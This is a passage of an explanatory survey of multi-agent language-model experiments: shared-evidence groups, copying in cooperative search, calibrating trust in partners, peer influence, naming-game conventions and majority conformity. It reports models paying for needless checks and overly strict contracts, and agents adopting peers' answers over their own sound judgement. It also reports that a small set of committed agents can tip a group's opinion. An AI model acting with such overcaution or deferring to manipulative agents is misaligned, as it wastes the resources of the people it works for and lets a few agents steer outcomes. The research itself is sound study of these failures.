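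A representative has to check the content of a claim rather than dismiss it because only one agent makes it or because the explanation is long. In a hidden-profile group, the agent with the decisive clue may be the only one arguing for its answer, and it may need more words than agents who repeat what everybody knows. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups check claims this way in *Right Answers, Wrong States*. They divided medical or disaster reports among several agents and gave one agent false evidence. Across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, groups answered 65% of the questions correctly but identified the misled agent only 14% of the time. Many questions didn't depend on the false evidence, but it stayed in the group's shared record and could cause a later decision to go wrong. Their remedy, ReGround, compares conflicting claims with what the other agents know and removes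 unsupported facts before anyone answers. With ReGround, groups identified the misled agent about four times as often on average, and their accuracy on the questions rose by about 18% relative to its original level.

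## Cooperative search and reliance on an imperfect partner

In a hidden-profile task, the group already holds all the clues it needs and only has to pool them. In a search task, the group has to find its evidence, and each member must choose between searching somewhere new and using what a colleague has found. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave this choice to groups of 16 agents searching a map.

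The map is a grid of 101 by 101 cells, each with a hidden score from 0 to a peak of 100. In each of 15 rounds, all the agents choose a cell at the same time and learn its score. Each agent also sees all the earlier choices and scores of three neighbours, and tries to maximise its own total. A cell gives the same score however many agents choose it, so there is no bonus for matching a neighbour. All the agents ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed. He and colleagues took the design from a 2012 experiment with people by Mason and Watts, and used the data from that experiment for comparison.

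Social information is unusually good in this game because a map searcher sees exactly what score it would get by moving to a neighbour's cell, whereas an urn player had to infer a draw from a guess. Moving there is a sure gain if that score beats the agent's own best, and usually wastes a turn if it doesn't.

### Copying by agents and by people

He and colleagues count a choice as copying when it is within a distance of 3 of any neighbour's choice in the previous round. For example, if a neighbour chose (40, 62), choosing (42, 64) counts as copying because the two cells are 2.8 apart. The table includes two standard search algorithms, which estimate the whole map from the scores seen so far and favour cells that look promising or uncertain. The ranges in the last column cover three levels of difficulty.

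| Who searched | Choices that were copies | Correlation between copying and payoff | Games in which someone scored at least 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 | not comparable (other maps) |
| Default agents | 77% | 0.25 | 25% to 54% |
| Agents told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 62% to 76% |
| Search algorithms | 74% to 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 | 91% to 99% |

The agents copied more than people did, but the agents that copied most did not earn much more than the rest. He and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly imitated positions without considering the scores enough.

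That may be right, but the measure can't distinguish moving to a neighbour's cell from staying put. Once a group has gathered in one place, an agent that never moves again counts as copying in every round. The models' groups did gather more tightly, with members 2 to 3 cells apart on average by the last round, compared with 10 for people. The weak correlation is also ambiguous, because a group that gathers on a lower peak copies a lot but earns only moderately, even if every member followed its best neighbour. Counting how often agents moved towards their highest-scoring neighbour would be a better test.

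The search algorithms copied about as often as the default agents and nearly always found the peak, so frequent copying is not a mistake in itself. But the algorithms found the peak early and then had good reason to stay there.

### Why early copying costs the group

The default agents lost variety before they had anyone to copy. They chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and sixteen agents on one cell learn only one score. On the hardest maps, about 5% of cells score 80 or more. Sixteen independent random guesses would find at least one of them with probability

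1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56,

while sixteen copies of one random guess would have only a 5% chance. Adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points.

Copying in the next few rounds does similar damage. The copier gains points, but the group learns almost nothing about the rest of the map from its turn, just as later players learned nothing about the urn from the third player's guess. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found this in a simpler task, where agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. Agents that could see their peers doing well with some options settled on those and stopped trying the others. Qwen agents with peers also completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when alone. Even with interventions against both problems, agents with peers did not reliably outperform solo agents.

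A group can get most of the benefit of copying even if it copies late. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, groups did well when their members first worked together on new solutions and then copied the best one. If everyone can see everyone else, a single round of copying brings the whole group up to the level of its best member, so the group loses little by waiting until the end to copy. It loses more by waiting in the map game, where every round counts toward the reward and each agent sees only three others.

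Spreading discoveries quickly can therefore help or hurt. Mason and Watts found that people earned more in networks with short paths between members. A later experiment built around a data science competition, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite in every trial. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* showed that either result can occur, depending on how members copy each other. Among the language-model agents, short paths helped only those that started at random. Even for them, the choice of network changed the average payoff by less than 3 points, much less than the sentence about the first move did.

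### Learning whom to check

Unlike a neighbour's score on the map, which is always true, a partner's work may be wrong. An agent therefore has to learn how reliable the partner is and decide whether to trust, check or replace it. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, mainly studied how agents learn a partner's reliability. In the game, four agents each know one part of a password, and the team escapes if one of them volunteers the correct password. An agent can rely on a teammate's part or pay a coin to check it. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies.

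The model under test played three of the four agents, and a script that always gave the right answer played the fourth. With memory of earlier games, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks per game than they did without it. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. Part of the drop may come from shorter games, because a team that escapes in the first round has fewer chances to check. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

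When the scripted teammate made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their later checks at that teammate, whereas the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. Targeting the teammate shows more precise learning about who failed. But Chen didn't calculate the best number of checks, so the experiment can't show whether a model trusted its teammate the right amount.

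### Calculating how much to trust

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, provide that missing standard. Their benchmark, published in October, contains 324 scenarios of three decisions each, covering work such as following advice, delegating jobs and reviewing plans. The prompt states how likely each partner is to succeed, what each action costs and what feedback it will produce. Chu and Huang can therefore work backwards from the last decision to find the best policy:

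total cost of an action = expected cost now + sum over possible feedback of (probability of that feedback × lowest expected cost afterwards).

In one scenario, an agent has to get three jobs done: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a larger job of type X. For each, it can delegate to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. Backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5, and failures cost 4, 8 and 12. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means succeeding 90% of the time, and otherwise succeeds 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the first job is

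(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.72.

Delegating the first job therefore has an expected cost of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, less than the backup's 1.8. Delegating the second has an expected cost of 0.28 × 8 = 2.24, which is also less than the backup's.

The final decision depends on what the agent has learned. If the partner completed the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5% by Bayes' rule. But the software change after the first job has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which would make the chance that it is good at X 50%. This lowers the overall figure to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

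| What happened to the first job | Chance that the partner completes the last job | Expected cost of delegating it | Cost of backup | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner succeeded | 73.5% | 3.18 | 3.50 | delegate |
| Partner failed | 51.0% | 5.88 | 3.50 | backup |
| Agent used the backup | 67.2% | 3.94 | 3.50 | backup |

The expected total costs of the two first moves are then:

- delegate: 1.12 + 2.24 + (0.72 × 3.18) + (0.28 × 3.50) = 6.63;
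- backup: 1.80 + 2.24 + 3.50 = 7.54.

Delegating the first job is better than using a backup by 0.91. The agent saves 0.68 on that job and gains the other 0.23 from seeing how the partner performs before the expensive last job. Using a backup guarantees the first result but doesn't show the agent how the partner performs.

The second job tests the partner's ability at Y, which does not predict its ability at X, so a failure on that job should not change the agent's final choice. An agent that became generally suspicious of its partner after the failure would pay for a backup it didn't need.

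### Where models trust too little or too much

Chu and Huang tested seven models, several of which now have successors. For each model, the table gives the share of scenarios in which it made all three decisions correctly, followed by its first decisions in three groups of scenarios.

| Model | All three decisions right | Bought a test that was not worth its cost (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) | Accepted a small cost to learn about a partner (of 15) |
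|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

In the scenarios with tests, the agent works with two contributors, one of which it may later replace. Models tested too much far more often than too little, buying 48% of the tests they should have skipped and skipping only 7% of those they should have bought. In 61 of the 108 needless purchases, the agent would have learned something about the contributor, but this would not have lowered later costs even if the test had been free. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046.

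Some models also bought too much protection. In one pair of histories, the partner's work under an ordinary contract either passed or failed a quality check. The best next step was to keep that contract after a pass and move to a stricter one after a failure. Chu and Huang found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the stricter contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed one after a failure. Their choices responded to the evidence in the right direction but were too cautious both times.

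In the scenario in the table's last column, Sonnet and Haiku made a subtler mistake. They reserved the routes of two advisers when they could have followed just one. Reserving both has a slightly lower cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68.

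In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always paid for an explicit audit when that was the best choice, but never chose the division of work that would have provided similar information. It seems to have recognised an option as a check only when it was labelled as one.

Chu and Huang separated learning from acting by giving the models the correct probabilities of each partner's state in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Wrong beliefs about the partner therefore explain only some of the mistakes. The samples are small, and each model ran only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

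The scores probably also reflect skill at calculation. A model has to compare several branches three steps ahead, so a poor result need not mean that it tends to distrust its partner. Unreadable replies also counted as errors and ended the scenario early, which removed 82 later decisions for DeepSeek and 98 for Qwen. Still, calculation errors alone would not obviously produce so many more needless tests than missed ones. Sol's result also shows that a language model can solve nearly all of these problems when the rules are explicit. With real partners, an agent isn't given exact probabilities and has to estimate them too.

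### Staying with the worse of two partners

An agent can estimate a partner's reliability only if it asks that partner enough questions. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, choosing between partner A, which was right 60% of the time, and partner B, which was right 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the agent had asked each partner and how often each had been right. It also included a reminder that a partner with few attempts might deserve more.

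Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all since replaced, tended to choose one partner almost every time, and in many runs that partner was B. This can happen if an agent tries each partner once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails its only question and B gets its first one right. A's success rate then stays at 0% and B's stays above 0%, so the agent never asks A again.

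Standard exploration algorithms avoid this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The one used for comparison picks the partner with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of questions so far and *n* is how often the agent has asked that partner. If B has answered 5 of 10 questions correctly and A has failed its only one, B scores 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99 and A scores 0 + 1.55, so A gets another chance.

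Settling on B does little harm when the partners are so similar, and 50 questions are too few to tell them apart reliably. More worryingly, Qwen2.5 7B often stayed with A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time.

The prompt included the record, so forgetting can't explain the failure. The agents acted on the record too early, which kept them from learning more. A further test with Qwen supports this explanation. Given one partner that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time, Qwen mostly chose the worse one during the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Putting the exploration formula in the prompt lowered this to 23.3% of runs, and having a calculator supply the scores lowered it to zero. Qwen could follow a good exploration policy when given the scores, but it could not reliably compute them itself.

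The problem also appeared in a more realistic group. Choi and colleagues report that when GPT-5 could consult three weaker models on difficult science questions, it chose Qwen2.5 7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

### Which model yields to a different model

An agent often has no record of its partner, only an answer and an explanation that contradict its own. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, using seven open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss series. Newer models now outperform these. Each model judged whether texts were positive, whether they were sarcastic and whether common-sense statements were true, then reconsidered after reading the answer and reasons of a model that disagreed.

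The researchers repeated each judgement ten times and measured how much the listener's probability of giving the peer's answer rose, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). Most scores were above 0.5. Scores varied more between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) than between speakers (0.10).

Models that answered more consistently when alone tended to be easier to persuade (rank correlation 0.61). Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave the same answer all ten times on about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its influence score there was 0.89. Consistency is probably a poor measure of confidence on this task, because most models called nearly everything sarcastic, and a model can repeat a default answer with little evidence for it.

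Model size didn't reliably predict the outcome either. When the researchers paired large and small models from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones at least as much as the large ones influenced them. Small Qwen models had much less effect on large ones.

Laustsen and colleagues also found that a listener's resistance could depend on seeing its own earlier answer, as it did in Ni and Zou's experiment. When they removed that answer and its explanation from the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's influence on Qwen2.5 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The same change did not affect Llama's susceptibility to Qwen.

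These results concern how models act on a single disagreement, and the prompts gave them no way to learn which partner was more reliable. Giving way sometimes improved accuracy, most of all on the sarcasm task, where the models had been weakest, but accuracy generally fell on the easier sentiment task.

### Training on a partner's track record

Training might teach an agent to use such a record when one is available. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model saw five earlier questions with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then both peers' answers to a new question. The researchers trained small models with a reward for the correct final answer and tested them in two further conditions. In one, the peers swapped roles on the new question, so the one that had been right was now wrong. In the other, both were wrong.

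After this training, Qwen2.5 3B answered 73.0% of mathematics questions correctly when it saw only the peers' answers. Swapping the peers lowered this to 62.2%, so the model had learned little from their records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, although the same model scored 64.9% when trained and tested without peers. It had apparently learned to pick one of the peers' two answers instead of working out its own. Also showing the peers' reasoning helped, but accuracy still fell from 86.5% to 48.7% when both were wrong.

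Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first receives only the history and identifies the most reliable peer. It then receives this assessment, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. Rewarding the first step separately raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1%, and to 100% when it was given the peers' reasoning.

The two-step method also helped larger models without any training. In a harder version of the task, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash (since replaced) answered 97.5% of difficult science questions correctly with the method, and 87.5% when it saw the peers' answers but not their history.

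The method largely solved the problem of identifying reliable peers, but it made acting on that knowledge riskier. When the trusted peer was suddenly wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. Its accuracy was also 35.0% when all four peers were wrong, compared with 72.5% without the history. Gemini got 90% of these questions right on its own, so it should have given its own judgement much more weight, even though trusting a peer with five right answers out of five is reasonable and it had no warning that the peer would fail.

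When all the peers were wrong, having the model answer first and then showing it its own answer beside theirs raised its accuracy to 55.0%. The gain was eight correct answers on a test of only 40 questions, and the model still did far worse than it could alone.

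## Naming games in which only agreement pays

In a naming game, any name works as long as the players agree on it, whereas a password or a delegated job can be wrong. The name carries no further information, unlike a hint in the card game Hanabi.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave this game to groups of 24 agents. At each step, a program pairs two agents at random, and both choose from the same ten letters at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice, and its prompt lists its last five games. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions the larger group. All the agents in a group ran the same model, either Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all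 four.

With each of the four models, groups came to use a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

### How a name spreads

An agent can't see the group, but it can treat its recent partners as a sample of it. If *b* is the share of those partners who chose a name, the agent can expect that name to earn

100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50 points.

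If four of an agent's last five partners chose M and one chose Q, the expected payoff is 70 points for M and −20 for Q. An agent that liked Q better would stick with it only if that preference were worth more than 90 points to it. Because the game rewards only coordination, taste is the only reason to choose Q.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* that this way of choosing, which game theorists call fictitious play, described Gemini 2.0 Flash agents well in a similar game. In a simple version, each agent chooses the name that most of its recent partners chose and copies its latest partner if there is a tie. Here are four agents following that rule with two names, starting with empty memories and random first choices.

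| Game | Players | Choices | Points each | What they will choose next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | M, M | +100 | M, M |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | Q, M | −50 | M, Q |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M, M | +100 | M, M |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | M, Q | −50 | Q, M |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | M, Q | −50 | M, M |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | M, M | +100 | M, M |

In games 2 and 4, the players swap names, so M becomes no more common. But by the fifth game, agent 1 has already met two partners who chose M, so a single Q doesn't change its choice, while agent 2 goes back to M. From then on, everyone chooses M, although no agent has met all the others or knows how many there are.

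Agent 3 began with Q and gave it up. It had no evidence that Q was the better name, so it lost only its first choice. The third urn player, by contrast, set aside a draw that was evidence about the urn. Agreement in a naming game therefore shows that agents will give up a preference, but not whether they would disregard evidence.

Local agreement doesn't always spread to the whole group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on fixed networks in which each could meet only three neighbours. Networks of tight clusters kept more competing names in use than well-mixed networks did. A longer memory made the clustered groups settle faster, but they stayed split between different names.

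### A bias that a first-move test misses

Although all letters were equally good, Flint Ashery and colleagues' groups settled on some much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because nearly every agent chose A on its first move. But in the main experiment, which used ten letters, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, and their groups still had favourites.

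Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the source by reducing the game to two letters, Q and M, and recording how Llama 3.1 70B chose after each possible history. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The next table rearranges their results for an agent's third game. Each row describes a history that ends in favour of one name, and an unbiased agent would have the same figure in both columns.

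| First two games | Chooses M when X is M | Chooses Q when X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on X twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mismatched, then matched on X | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on the other name, then met a partner who chose X | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Mismatched twice, the second time with a partner who chose X | 84.8% | 45.1% |

Averaged over all eight histories, the agent chooses M 56.3% of the time. The last row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%. An agent that has mismatched twice has seen one partner choose each name, so its memory favours neither, and Llama 3.1 breaks the tie towards M. Later agents then encounter M more often, match on it more often and keep choosing it.

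Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises even when individual agents have none. That is slightly misleading, because each agent does have a bias, but it appears only once the agent has something to remember, so a test with an empty memory can't detect it. A researcher could detect it without a group by showing one agent an invented history of two mismatches. The group supplies such histories, and its feedback turns a six-point lean into a convention.

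### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used exactly this kind of measurement to study much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can be in only

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

states, since each remembered game has four possible results. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then simulated groups from those probabilities without running the model again. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real language-model agents. They covered QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all now outdated, and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

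Groups of 24 agents departed from single agents' first-move preferences in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents amplified a preference that single agents already had. With "White" and "African", single agents had no preference, but their groups usually settled on "African". With "straight" and "gay", the groups mostly settled on "gay", which single agents had disfavoured. The direction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

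Larger groups were more predictable. The table gives GPT-4o's results for "White" and "African".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance explains most of the effect of group size. When unbiased agents make their first choice, the share choosing one word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in a group of ten, but by less than 2 points in a group of 1,000. A small group can therefore settle on either word because of early chance differences. In a large group, these differences average out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White").

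Group size can reverse the result. Llama agents preferred "straight" when alone, and most groups switched to "gay" only when they had six or more members. A developer who tested one agent or a group of four would have predicted the wrong word for a group of fifty. A few large Llama groups never agreed, because neither word in their pair was a stable consensus.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from what single agents prefer. Nobody is worse off if a group says "his" instead of "her" in a game where either word earns the same points. The practical worry is that a similar drift could affect choices that do matter, which this game can't test.

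### Following the majority without a reward

Points for matching give an agent a good reason to follow its partners. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes a game without such points. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, *k* or *z*. One at a time, agents see a list of all their "friends" and the opinion each supports, then reply with the opinion they want to support. They have no memory, they aren't shown their own current opinion, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree.

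Nine of the ten models, all from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and since replaced, fitted the same curve:

chance of choosing *k* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × *m*)].

Here *m* is the share supporting *k* minus the share supporting *z*, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports *k*, so *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, the next agent chooses *k* 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. With *β* = 1, the figure is about 60%. With *β* = 3, it is 77%, and the majority grows. Any value above 1 produces a lasting majority. For complete agreement, *β* must reach roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

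In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above the value needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

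De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, since the human figure comes from research on social ties, whereas the agents only had to read a list and name a letter.

De Marzo said in an interview for Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. GPT-4o groups of 1,000 always agreed in the naming game, which is consistent with this. But those agents also saw only five past games instead of a list of 999 opinions, so the reward may not be why they agreed.

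It is also unclear how much this behaviour depends on the letters being attributed to people. Changing "friends" to "people" or rewording the request made little difference to the most advanced models, but every version listed some kind of person beside each letter. A list of letters without names would provide the same control as the speaker-free text in the quiz experiments.

### Opinions with moral content

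Models rarely care whether they support *k* or *z*, but they do have leanings on politics and ethics. In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political or social, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice, and a few were trivial, such as cats against dogs. The nine models included Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since replaced. Their choices fitted the same curve with one addition:

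chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*))],

where *h* is the model's own bias, expressed as the size of the majority that would have the same effect.

A group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour if *β* is above 1 and *h* is small enough. The limit on *h* is

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) × artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2, this is about 0.27. Take a model with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. When the group is evenly divided, each agent chooses the favoured opinion 69% of the time, and the group moves towards it. But if nearly everyone starts on the other side, the group stays there, with about 94% supporting the opinion that the same agents would have rejected from an even start.

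Gemma 3 27B behaved like this when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification, but when 90% started with biological sex classification, virtually all groups stayed with it. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma's bias was strong enough that every group ended with renewables, whatever the starting split. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

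Temporary pressure can have the same effect as a lopsided start. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their choice to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept it after the added agents were removed. In the renewable energy case, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn that small numbers of manipulative agents could tip a group. They report cases where fewer than 10% were enough, but in their main example the added agents made up 41% of the enlarged group.

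Giving up a preference with moral weight, as these groups did, is more troubling than giving up a letter. But "misaligned" again means only that a group departs from its own choice at an even start, and reasonable people hold both views on many of these questions. The design also makes resistance unusually hard, because agents can't see their own earlier opinions and so can't try to stay consistent with them. Some of Ni and Zou's agents gave in far more often when the researchers hid their first answers. The prompt also didn't ask for reasons or attach any consequence to the choice. The experiment shows that a list of opinions can outweigh a model's leaning. A version in which agents could see and defend their own position would show how often this happens in a real discussion.

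### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

In the naming game, researchers test the strength of a convention by adding committed agents, which always choose a different name. The rule from the worked example, that an ordinary agent switches when at least three of its last five partners chose the new name, suggests why the number of committed agents matters so much. If 10% of a large group is committed, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents will meet that condition at any time, and the old name stays in use. If 25% is committed, about 10% of ordinary agents will meet it. Their switch raises the share of agents using the new name to about 33%, which leads more ordinary agents to switch.

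Under this rule, the tipping point is about 17%. It rises to about 40% if agents switch only after four of five partners have used the new name. A small difference in how much contrary experience agents need before switching can therefore more than double the minority required.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measured the tipping point for small open-weight models, most of them already outdated. The groups again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games, and the share of committed agents ranged from 10% to 40%. In the human experiment used for comparison, conventions tipped when the committed share was between 21% and 25%.

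| Smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 14B |
| 30% | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B |
| 40% | Qwen3 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3 mini |
| More than 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

Bin Tareaf points out that no model falls within the human range. This means little for the two models that needed a 20% minority, because one agent is about 4% of the group. The other seven seem to keep a convention longer than people did. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 14B needed a larger minority than both the 32B and the 8B versions.

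Flint Ashery and colleagues found an even wider spread, partly because they tested both the name that a model's groups tended to favour and the one they tended to avoid. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B groups that started on their less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents. Llama 3 agents remembered only three games in this test, while the others remembered five. Agents with a shorter memory forget the old convention sooner, so this difference may explain some of the gap between models.

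### Whether the models repeat a game they have read about

The models' training data probably includes the large scientific literature on naming games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing published results instead of forming their own conventions. Their observed behaviour would be the same in either case. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge.

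Barrie and Törnberg also object that convergence is trivial because the program's rules make agents keep the last name that matched. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues weaken this objection. Their agents remember mismatches as well as matches, and nothing forces them to repeat a name, yet nearly all groups converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered the main charge by also asking models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time. Repeating a successful name is sound advice for two players, but agents who followed it rigidly in a large group would get stuck, with different pairs keeping different names. Knowing how to win the two-player game therefore doesn't by itself produce agreement among 24 agents.

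The reply also argues that no textbook says whether Q or M should win, so training on such studies can't explain why different models favour different letters. Agents reproducing a memorised outcome should also defend an established convention, but committed minorities overturned it, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned theirs spontaneously.

These points rule out a fixed script for the whole group, but not a learned habit of matching whatever recent partners did, which would produce both convergence and minority takeovers. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that models may have such a habit and call it a natural response to the prompt. The remaining disagreement is largely about what the groups can be used to study. Where the habit came from matters little for studying how language-model agents behave together, but a great deal if researchers want to use them as substitutes for people. Barrie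 and Törnberg note that people have this problem too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, whether a model could name an experiment from its instructions didn't predict how it behaved. Fast agreement had a simpler explanation, which is that the agents favored the same name from the start. In five models with full records, all of the first twenty games were matches on the first name in the list, which every agent saw in the same order. When each agent received its own random order, these models took 75 to 129 games to settle instead of 50, and still converged on the same name. The agents evidently shared a preference for the name itself, as copies of one model easily might. A standard naming-game algorithm without such a preference needed about 2,000 games.

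Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list position can't explain their results, and two of their four models initially had no measurable favourite name. In a harder test, Bin Tareaf gave agents points for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse their tendency to form conventions. Agents guided by the points should have stopped matching, although identical agents with similar memories may find it hard to differ on purpose.

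## Hanabi, where a partner's hint means more than it says

Conventions in the cooperative card game Hanabi, unlike the names in a naming game, help players work out facts about hidden cards. A player loses evidence by ignoring a convention, but can misread a hint by assuming one that the partner doesn't share.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and a discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when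 a player plays a card that doesn't fit. If it loses all three, it scores zero under the standard rules.

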